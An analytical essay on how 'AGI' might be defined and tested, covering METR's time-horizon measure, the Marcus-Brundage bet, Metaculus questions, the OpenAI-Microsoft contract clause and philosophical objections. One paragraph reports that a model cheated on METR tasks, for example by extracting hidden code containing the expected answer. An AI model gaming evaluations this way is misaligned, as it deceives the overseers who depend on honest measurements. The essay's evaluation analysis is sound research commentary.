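A demonstration shows that a system can do something once. To show how often it succeeds, METR uses a measure called the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR pays skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long each takes them. It runs each model six times on every task. Then it fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. In a simple form the curve is

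P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t / h)ᵇ]

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80% time horizon is the length of task at which the curve predicts success four times in five. Neither figure is the time for which a model can work alone, which is a common misreading. They measure how difficult a task the model can manage, using human working time as the unit.

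GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's 80% figure for it as 25 minutes. These two numbers fix the curve, with b at about 0.8, so we can read off what it would imply for stricter standards:

| Required success rate | Longest task GPT-5 could handle, in human working time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
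| 95% | About 4 minutes (extrapolated) |
| 99% | About 30 seconds (extrapolated) |

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. The last two rows therefore show how fast the curve falls and shouldn't be taken as measurements.

The drop in task length from 50% to 80% success was larger for a later model. METR's first estimate, in February 2026, was that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a programmer 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% chance of completing one that takes 1 hour 3 minutes.

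These figures are less exact than they look. In March METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its model that had raised the 50% horizons of recent systems by as much as a quarter. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Opus 4.6 a corrected 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because Opus 4.6 succeeded at most of the tasks, which left few long ones to show where it begins to fail. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

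*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November 2026, added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. A long time horizon on software tasks is therefore a poor guide to reliability at work that a program can't check.

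A 50% success rate also doesn't show whether a model fails at the same tasks each time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the tasks that had mixed results. A user who learned which tasks the model always completed could rely on it for those.

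A judge also has to decide how to count cheating. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 50 succeed honestly, 20 succeed by cheating and 30 fail. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% if the judge discards the attempts that involved cheating and 70% if nobody notices the cheating. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's measured horizon depended heavily on how cheating was counted.

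People fail at long tasks too, so a fixed success rate may be the wrong standard for "human-level". *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, instead estimates the task length at which a model becomes less reliable than people. As the title suggests, the answer can be absurdly long with METR's human results unadjusted. If better-paid people could have done about twice as well on the longest tasks, the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 would be only 36 minutes. The method is therefore very sensitive to how hard the human testers tried, but it measures the right thing for any definition that compares machines with people.

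A checkable claim might be that Astra does at least 80% of a hidden set of office tasks as well as the median professional. The claim would specify that Astra runs in the harness OpenAI sells, gets no help except answers about what the client wants, and costs no more than a professional's fee. Brockman and Huang may believe something like this or something much weaker, but readers can't tell which from their statements.

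### The Marcus-Brundage bet

One way to decide is to agree on a test in advance, as Marcus and Brundage did on December 30, 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. They chose ten tasks, and Brundage wins their bet if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027. Both accept that that result would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

| | Task | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch a new film, follow the plot, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Ordinary adults |
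| 2 | Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adults |
| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, as good as those in the *New York Times*, without made-up facts | Ordinary adults |
| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adults |
| 5 | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Experts |
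| 6 | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or by talking with a non-expert | Experts |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | The very best |
| 8 | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | The very best |
| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | The very best |
| 10 | Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | The very best |

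The right-hand column follows the two men's own grouping, which overstates what ordinary adults can do in the third row. For tasks 7 to 9, the AI must work with little or no human involvement. The two men left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on progress in robotics.

The bet's terms settle several of the questions about systems and costs. The work can't be split among ten completely separate systems, though some tailoring to each task is fine. A panel that both men accept will judge the outcome, and it may consult anyone and take months to decide. The judges don't have to see every task performed, because the bet is about what is feasible at modest cost, and a company might never choose to have its AI write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. This avoids penalising AI for tasks nobody tried, but the judges may have to decide whether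 AI could do something it has never done.

The odds are 10 to 1. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice, and if Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both have promised to donate the same sums whoever wins, so only the choice of charities is at stake. If the money were at stake, the bet would be worth making for Brundage only if he thought his chance of winning was above 10/11, or about 91%. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

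Brundage's difficulty is that only seven of the tasks can be done without prize-winning work, so even an AI that did all seven would need a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel-level discovery to reach eight. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and a reader made the same point under the original post. The objection is fair if AGI requires eight successes. But Marcus and Brundage claim only that eight would be strong evidence of AGI, so a system with six could also be generally intelligent.

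The tenth task became more precise after Ernest Davis, who had first proposed it, discussed it with Daniel Litt. The AI now has to convert the proofs in 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, which may rely only on results that formal libraries already contain or that it can reach with limited extra reading. It must get all 20 right. If it has the same chance p of success with each paper, and success with one does not affect the others, it passes with probability

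p²⁰

If a system is right 95% of the time, its chance of being right 20 times in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. It would fail nearly two times in three, even though most mathematicians would consider it excellent. It would need to be right 96.6% of the time to have an even chance of passing, and 99.5% of the time to have a 90% chance.

If a proof assistant revealed every failure and the system could retry each failed paper once, with the same 95% chance of success, its success rate per paper would rise to 99.75% and its chance of getting all 20 to about 95%. But Lean cannot catch a mistranslated statement, so people would have to find those failures. The judges have the final say on the test, so they could decide whether to allow retries.

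On the day of Astra's launch, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. OpenAI announced the Navier-Stokes proof five days later. An Anthropic model has since produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which suggests that the tenth task is within reach, although that task requires 20 successes out of 20 and this proof is one. Astra and its successor have also mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games, but these are much simpler than most commercial video games.

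The ninth task is the hardest to judge. Solving one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems is surely as hard as much Nobel-winning work, and by OpenAI's account people did little beyond choosing the problem. But there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, and the judges would have to decide whether the proof shifted a paradigm or settled a question within an existing one. If they accepted it, Brundage would no longer need the Pulitzer or Oscar tasks, but he would still need the first six tasks and the tenth.

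An AI known only for merged pull requests and new theorems could pass at most three of the ten tasks: the code, the formal proofs and, if the panel is lenient, the discovery.

### Metaculus's "weakly general AI" question

Metaculus, the prediction website, has asked since January 2020 when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI system. The question sets four requirements, all meant to be easy for a typical person with a university education:

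1. Reliably pass a typed Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots.
2. Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which common sense reveals what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the solver has to say what is too big.
3. Score as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
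4. Learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms of its first level, after less than 100 hours of play.

One unified system has to do all four tasks, so four programs behind one name wouldn't count. The system should be able to explain its answer to an exam question, for example, or report on its progress during the game.

In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game from 1984, the player has to climb down ladders, cross a rope and jump over a rolling skull to reach a key before scoring anything. This is hard for a program that learns from its score, because it gets no feedback until then. DeepMind's Atari-playing system of 2015, which beat people at many other games, scored zero. A specialised method called Go-Explore later mastered the game, but it used billions of frames of play, while a hundred hours is about 22 million. Go-Explore also could not hold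 a conversation about the game.

The question can resolve only when the last of its requirements has been met, and the last may not be the hardest. Suppose that by some date a single system has a 99% chance of meeting each of the first three requirements and a 60% chance of meeting the fourth, the old game. If the chances are independent, the question has only a 58% chance of resolving by then, and nearly all of the doubt comes from the game. The game requirement may also be met late because a company gains little from showing that its model can play the game within the limit, and somebody has to run the test and publish the result.

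In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which are far harder than anything in the SAT. Yet in September, Metaculus' question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was still open. Its 1,675 forecasters gave a median date of April 2027, and the middle half of their forecast ran from January 2026 to May 2030. A forecaster could have believed that the abilities behind all four requirements already existed and still have predicted a date years away.

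The other requirements are also dated. One relies on the Loebner Prize, which last ran in 2019. Another concerns SAT exams, and models that learn from much of the internet have almost certainly seen more than ten of them, so a strict reader would disqualify every leading model, however well it did on a new exam. Metaculus's moderators can accept a comparable test in some cases, but then the result depends on their judgment instead of a clear rule.

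A companion question drops the "weakly" and asks about "general AI". Its Turing test lasts two hours, with questioners who try to expose the machine and can send images and sound. The system must also score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average in a broad exam by Hendrycks and others, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. It must also control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model car from instructions made for people. This question tests a wider range of abilities, but it could get stuck on the model car in the same way as the first question on the game.

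Neither question requires the system to prove a new theorem. A system that could only write code and prove theorems would meet one requirement of the stronger question, the programming problems, and at most one of the weaker question, the exam.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft involved far more money than a charity bet. According to Huxiu, Microsoft committed $13 billion to OpenAI between 2019 and 2023 and received about $30 billion from the partnership between 2023 and 2025, mostly by selling computing. OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's rights to later technology by declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI. This provision was meant to keep something so important from becoming one company's property.

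OpenAI's contract with Microsoft used the term "AGI" from OpenAI's charter without defining it more precisely, so the decision depended on the judgment of OpenAI's board, an interested party. The board had a reason to declare AGI early, because OpenAI would then keep its best technology, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute any declaration.

The profit test added in 2023 was whether OpenAI's systems *could* generate profits of roughly $100 billion. Accountants can count profits already earned, but judging potential profits requires a forecast of prices, costs and competition. Profit is also the wrong measure of general intelligence, because narrow products can be very profitable, and a system with every human ability might earn little if rivals sold equally good ones cheaply.

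In October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised and Microsoft took a stake of about 27%, the companies agreed on an independent expert panel. The panel addressed the conflict of interest but not the missing definition, so two honest panels could still have reached opposite verdicts on the same model by comparing it with different people. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged.

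Two months later Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the trigger with dates, which leave no room for dispute. Microsoft's licence now runs until 2032 and OpenAI's payments until 2030, whatever happens to the technology. By the time Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, his opinion no longer affected who owned what, which may be why he could give it so freely.

### How the three procedures compare

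| | Clarity | Resistance to gaming | Fit with what people mean by AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus-Brundage bet | Mixed: "20 out of 20" is exact, but "Oscar-calibre" is a matter of taste | Fairly good: judges both sides accept, a cost limit and no team of ten separate systems | Broad, but the pass mark is too high for a typical person |
| Metaculus's weaker question | High on paper, lower now that some of its tests are out of date | Weak on leaked questions, though little money depends on the result | Too narrow: four old tests, with no long projects or paid work |
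| The contract, before April 2026 | Low for the board and the panel, higher for the profit threshold | Poor until the panel, since both parties had billions at stake | Depends entirely on the panel; profit is a bad substitute |

Tests with clearer rules tend to be a worse fit for what people mean by general intelligence. Metaculus could write exact rules because it chose small, well-defined tests, but a system can pass those without being very general. Marcus and Brundage chose tasks that people would recognise as signs of a capable mind, but they needed a panel to judge the results because no formula can determine whether a screenplay is good.

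Whether a test gets gamed depends as much on the stakes as on the rules. The SAT is easy to prepare for, but no company will spend heavily to resolve a question on a forecasting site. If a contract worth billions depended on the SAT, the exam would become useless within months, because a company could train a model on thousands of imitation exams. A high-stakes decision needs tasks that stay hidden until the test and judges who gain nothing from either answer.

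One procedure could combine the best parts of the three. A panel like the one in the 2025 contract could apply a list of tasks as broad as the bet's, leaving out the prize-winning work if the comparison is with ordinary adults. It could set numerical pass marks where the work allows, as Metaculus does, and require, say, 18 successes out of 20 instead of perfection. A system that succeeds on 95% of attempts would then pass about 92% of the time, and one that succeeds on 80% would pass about 21% of the time. The panel could also accept a harder test in place of an easier one that nobody has run, so that a single missing result, such as a score on a forty-year-old video game, would not delay the verdict.

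## Whether AGI can have a single fixed definition

Even a well-designed panel would need a definition to apply, and nearly thirty years after Gubrud used the phrase, nobody has written one that most people accept. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) traces much of the confusion to people using different definitions without saying so. There are four common explanations for the differences. The term "AGI" may be vague, like "tall". It may refer to a cluster of features, none of which is required. People may define it differently because they want different things from AGI. Or the term may not name anything coherent.

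### A boundary nobody can see

A vague word has clear cases but no sharp boundary. One grain of sand is not a heap and a million grains can be, yet adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. The same puzzle arises for AGI. If developers added one small skill at a time to a chess program until it could do everything a person can, it would be hard to believe that any one skill, such as converting ounces to grams, had turned a narrow system into a general one.

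OpenAI's executives sometimes talk about AGI this way. Siegler notes that Brockman called it a "gray, fuzzy thing" at Astra's launch, and Windows Central reports that Altman said it might already have "whooshed by".

If AGI were only a vague term, people could easily accept a somewhat arbitrary definition. Nobody knows the exact day a child becomes an adult, so the law picks a birthday, and most people accept that the choice is partly arbitrary. Vagueness also doesn't explain why people disagree so sharply about AGI. Most people will agree that a man slightly above average height is tallish, but Huang responded to Astra by saying that AGI had arrived, while Walsh expected the system to fail at things an eight-year-old can do. If the boundary were the only problem, better systems would end the argument by moving well past it. But a system with uneven abilities can improve at code and proofs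 for years without improving at what a critic thinks is missing.

### A cluster of features

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that no single feature seems common to everything we call a game. Chess has a winner, for example, but throwing a ball against a wall does not. Games resemble one another in overlapping ways, like members of a family. AGI may be similar, in that a system would need enough features from a cluster such as conversation, learning, lasting memory, planning, working alone, practical skill and invention, but no particular one.

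This explains why it is easy to find a person who lacks some proposed requirement. Henry Molaison could not form lasting memories of new events, and the nurse had never proved a theorem, but both had general intelligence. It also explains why the idea once seemed clearer. In people the features usually come together, so nobody had to decide which of them mattered until AI systems had some without the others.

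A cluster definition still needs a threshold. Suppose a system counts as AGI if it has at least k of n features. Any two systems that qualify must then share at least

2k − n

features, or none if that number is negative. With seven features and a threshold of five, they share at least three. With a threshold of three, they might have nothing in common, and the label would say very little about either. A threshold of seven would make every feature a requirement again. The cluster account leaves the choice of threshold open, along with the question of whether some features should count more than others.

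### A word people want for different purposes

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as democracy and art. People who understand these concepts still disagree about how to apply them, partly because applying them is a form of praise. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, by J. E. Aguilera Briones, finds several of the same properties in "AGI". The term expresses praise, what it describes has many parts, and people who use it one way know that others use it differently. The paper doesn't claim a complete fit, because Gallie may also have required people on all sides to recognise a shared exemplar. Even a partial fit suggests that more evidence about what AI can do won't end the disagreement by itself.

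People use the term for different purposes. An economist predicting unemployment cares about what a system can produce and at what cost. A psychologist may care more about how it learns. A safety regulator might want a threshold well below the full range of human abilities, since a system could be dangerous while lacking many of them.

Companies also have a financial interest in how AGI is defined. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that definitions mostly serve the financial interests of those trying to build AGI, or the beliefs of a fringe movement. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) adds that companies' definitions become tied to the strengths of their own models. A company with a financial interest can still write a good definition, but it is worth asking whether someone without a model to sell would have chosen it.

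One way to test whether a dispute is only about a word is to ban the word. Suppose Huang and Marcus each had to describe what Astra can and cannot do without saying "AGI". If their descriptions matched, they would have been disagreeing only about the label. People usually lose interest in a dispute when they discover this. They are less likely to do so with AGI, because the label can attract investment and rights to OpenAI's technology once depended on it.

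### Whether the word names anything

In *Tech Words Mean Anything (and Nothing)*, the writer Andrew Glassner (2026) complains about how people use the word "AGI", comparing its meaning to a cloud that disappears when anyone looks closely. When he hears the word outside a technical paper, he mentally replaces it with "bopperousness". Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, tries to prove mathematically that no absolute notion of AGI exists.

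Majumdar defines AGI relative to four things: a family of tasks, a distribution (how often each task comes up), a measure of performance, and a budget of time, computing and other resources. An AGI must meet nine conditions relative to these, including succeeding at most tasks, learning new ones and coping with small changes. Majumdar considers the claim that a system is AGI undefined, rather than false, if the four things aren't specified.

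The phrase "human-level" is incomplete because people differ in ability, education and access to tools, and there is no standard list of tasks or way of combining the results. A definition can make the phrase more specific by naming a comparator and a cost limit, as the Forecasting Research Institute's does.

Majumdar also argues that no system can be good at learning in general, citing a "no free lunch" theorem, according to which all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose each day is either wet or dry, and a forecaster has seen three dry days. If every four-day sequence is equally likely, the fourth day is as likely to be wet as dry, and no method can predict it better than a coin toss. But the theorem assumes that every possible pattern is equally likely, so the past is no guide to the future. Real weather has patterns, and so do most things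 people want to learn about.

The central theorem says that a system can be AGI relative to one distribution of tasks and not relative to another. To prove it, Majumdar uses one distribution containing only a task the system does well, another containing only a task it does badly, and pass marks between the system's scores on the two tasks. A chess program could therefore be "general" if chess were the only task, which suggests that the definition should require a varied set of tasks. A relative property can still be useful. Speed is relative, yet police can fine speeding drivers because everyone measures their speed relative to the road. An agreed set of tasks could serve as a similar shared reference for AGI.

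Majumdar's other results are weaker than they first appear:

- **Small changes.** The abstract says that "arbitrarily small" changes to the distribution can stop a system from being AGI. The theorem covers only changes larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If a system may fail at 5% of tasks and actually fails at 1%, more than another 4% of the tasks would have to change from ones it passes to ones it fails. Only a system right at the pass mark is as fragile as the abstract suggests.
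- **Robustness.** Majumdar argues that no system can withstand an unrestricted range of changes to its tasks. The proof works only if the allowed failure rate is zero, but Majumdar's own definition requires it to be above zero.
- **Certification.** Majumdar concludes that no program can reliably certify AGI. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has some given property. Rice's theorem applies to programs that may run forever, while Majumdar's systems have fixed budgets. A judge can run such a system until its budget is used up and look at the result.

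When there are too many tasks to try them all, a judge can test a random sample. If a system passes 970 of 1,000 tasks, its true pass rate is very probably within about one percentage point of 97%. Like a driving test, this provides evidence of ability but not proof. Where Rice's theorem applies, it rules out a method that works on every program, but it doesn't prevent anyone from reaching a verdict on a particular system such as Astra.

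Majumdar establishes that a claim of AGI needs a set of tasks, a measure and a budget. This is a good reason to add what the existing definitions leave out, but it does little to show that nobody can complete them.

### Whether people are general

Another argument for incoherence is that even human intelligence is not general. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, and three colleagues argue this in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that evolution specialised people for the tasks that mattered to their survival, and that we think we are general because we don't notice what we can't do. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, loses to programs that are not especially hard to write, so they consider him good at chess only by human standards.

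Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues because it uses people as its model of generality, which is contradictory if people are not general. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as too demanding, since no finite system can be highly skilled in every environment a computer could simulate. That objection is hasty, because Legg and Hutter's formula measures degrees of intelligence and gives most of the weight to simple environments.

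Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy must do worse as it spreads that energy over more tasks. With infinitely many tasks, each would get almost nothing. The argument assumes that tasks have little in common, but someone who learns arithmetic once can use it in cooking, bookkeeping and physics. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning related tasks together can help, but warn that unrelated ones can interfere with each other. The mathematics of 2026 counts somewhat against their view, since Claude, a general model, has gone far beyond what the specialised AlphaProof managed in 2024. However, a specialised system built with Claude's resources might do better still.

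Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk answered LeCun's argument in December 2025. They said that he had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They are probably right about the fraction, but the word "general" can be useful without covering every possible problem. A general practitioner doesn't perform brain surgery, but the title still distinguishes that doctor from a cardiologist. Similarly, "general" distinguishes Deep Blue from a system that can learn most of what people learn. Goldfeder and colleagues say that a misleading name for a field's main goal can misdirect its research, for instance towards imitating people. This may be a good reason to change the name,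 but the distinction would remain.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns. Measuring learning instead of existing skill is an improvement for the reasons Chollet gave. But the new goal covers every human task, so it is broader than several definitions of AGI. It also doesn't specify which people the system must exceed, and Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they have not defined "useful". They avoid the problem posed by the no-free-lunch theorem by ignoring useless tasks, and someone defining AGI can do the same.

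### Moved goalposts

Some people who remember the AI debates of about 2010 think AGI arrived years ago and everyone else changed the meaning of the word. They argue that by the standards of that time, a machine had general intelligence if it could play chess, talk about the game and then change the subject. Language models could do this by about 2021. Nobody had required AGI to do advanced mathematics or replace a company's programmers.

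Others reply that no such agreed standard existed. Goertzel and Pennachin wrote in their 2007 book that general intelligence was not a fully well-defined term. Some earlier standards, including Gubrud's in 1997 and Nilsson's employment test in 2005, were also much harder to meet than holding a conversation about chess. The models of 2021 met some of the loose descriptions but none of these demanding ones. Whether the standard for AGI seems to have been raised therefore depends on which earlier description is quoted.

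Sceptics can also seem to move the goalposts when none of them has changed their mind. Suppose that in 1990 Anna would have called a machine intelligent if it could beat the world chess champion, Ben if it could pass for a person in conversation, and Carla only if it could do any office job. Anna stops objecting in 1997 and Ben in 2025. The public then hears only from Carla, so "the sceptics" seem to keep asking for more. Showing that someone has moved the goalposts requires knowing what that person said before.

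Less than a week after the Riemann proof, a fellow researcher told Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the risks of AI, that AI had never come up with a question as important as the Riemann hypothesis because it was incapable of real creativity. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026). He adds that AI could hardly have met the standard yet, because mathematicians take years to decide that a problem is that important, and the best models had been doing independent research-level mathematics for less than a year.

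Häggström's point about timing is convincing. His charge of goalpost-moving is harder to assess, because he doesn't say whether the researcher had ever accepted a proof as enough. Hassabis was already asking for original conjectures well before November. In a fairer version of the researcher's test, specialists would judge whether an AI's conjectures are worth working on now, and the conjectures wouldn't need to have been famous for 160 years.

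### Telling a moved standard from a poor proxy

Most tests of intelligence are proxies. People choose something easy to observe because they expect it to accompany something harder to observe. If a machine passes a test and a critic asks for a different one, the critic should name an ability the old test was supposed to reveal and show that the machine lacks it, which would mean the old test was a poor proxy. The critic should also say what result would be enough now. A critic who rejects the old test only because a machine passed it has moved the standard.

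Deep Blue won at chess without the wider abilities that people had expected a champion to need. Chess was therefore a poor proxy for general intelligence, and people clearly had a good reason to stop using it.

The Turing test is a more mixed case. In the 2025 study where GPT-4.5 passed the test, conversations lasted only five minutes, and ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns people's statements back into questions, fooled the judges 23% of the time. Language models at the time also failed at ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that untrained people could solve, so passing a short conversation test did not show that a system could learn unfamiliar things. It was reasonable to ask for a longer test with expert questioners. But if someone promised to accept that longer test, then rejects it after a machine passes and doesn't name anything the machine lacks, they have moved the standard.

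For theorem proving, the answer depends on what the proofs were supposed to show. AlphaProof had already shown by 2024 that theorem proving was a poor proxy for general intelligence. A critic can therefore deny that the Riemann proof establishes AGI without moving anything. But a proof is direct evidence of the ability to solve mathematical problems. Someone who said in 2020 that AI would never solve a famous problem, and now says that solving them was never real mathematics, needs a better reason than the fact that AI solved one. (Philosophers who think a proof must give people understanding do have a separate reason.)

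### Fixing, replacing or dropping the term

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones recommends fixing a definition before judging any system by it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of work explication, which means replacing a loose everyday concept with a more exact one designed for a purpose. Aguilera Briones scores definitions on five criteria and also asks who wrote each one, who benefits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may revise it.

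Aguilera Briones applied the method to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on performance supported the claim, but Google DeepMind's levels, the test of ten mental domains and Chollet's measure of learning did not. The economic definitions required evidence about jobs that nobody had supplied. The verdicts may be out of date because the evidence came from 2024 and 2025, and Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone. Even so, the same evidence led to different verdicts under different definitions.

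Nobody has the authority to settle the definition of "AGI" by vote, as the International Astronomical Union did for "planet" in 2006. After astronomers discovered Eris, an object about the size of Pluto, they had to either add to the list of planets or remove Pluto from it. The union adopted a definition that excluded both. Many people disliked the result, but astronomers generally accept the union's authority over names.

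The parties to a contract, or a legislature, can still fix a definition for their own use. They risk choosing a poor proxy, such as skill at a 1984 video game in Metaculus's question. Their definition may also be of little use to others, since a threshold for ending a software licence is almost no help to an economist studying unemployment. AGI can have a fixed definition for each purpose, but a single definition for all of them would serve some badly.

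Forecasters can avoid the term by predicting specific abilities, as Cotra did. AI companies have also moved toward naming specific abilities. Gizmodo links Altman's doubts about the term to OpenAI's decision to talk instead about building an AI capable of autonomous research. Such predictions are easier to check, but some are still hard to score. Cotra had trouble even with the one about a children's birthday party, because AI seemed able to do each step but there was no clear case of it doing the whole job.

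A list of abilities doesn't capture generality. A company could train a system for every item on the list, and the system might still fail at a task that isn't on it. Choosing the items at random from a much larger hidden set would help, but someone would have to define that set, which brings back most of the problems of defining AGI.

The remaining option is to stop using the term. In January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*). By August he was calling AGI "not a super useful term". OpenAI was using it again thirteen months later, when Brockman was welcoming reporters to "the AGI era". Hanna and Bender would presumably be glad if people stopped using the term, because they think it helps technology executives avoid accountability.

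But dropping the term could release companies from promises. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it would stop competing with and start helping any project that came close to building AGI first, if that project shared its values and took safety seriously. If "AGI" means nothing, nobody can say when that promise applies. OpenAI could rewrite the promise using a list of abilities or a new term, but people would soon argue about those too if billions of dollars depended on them.
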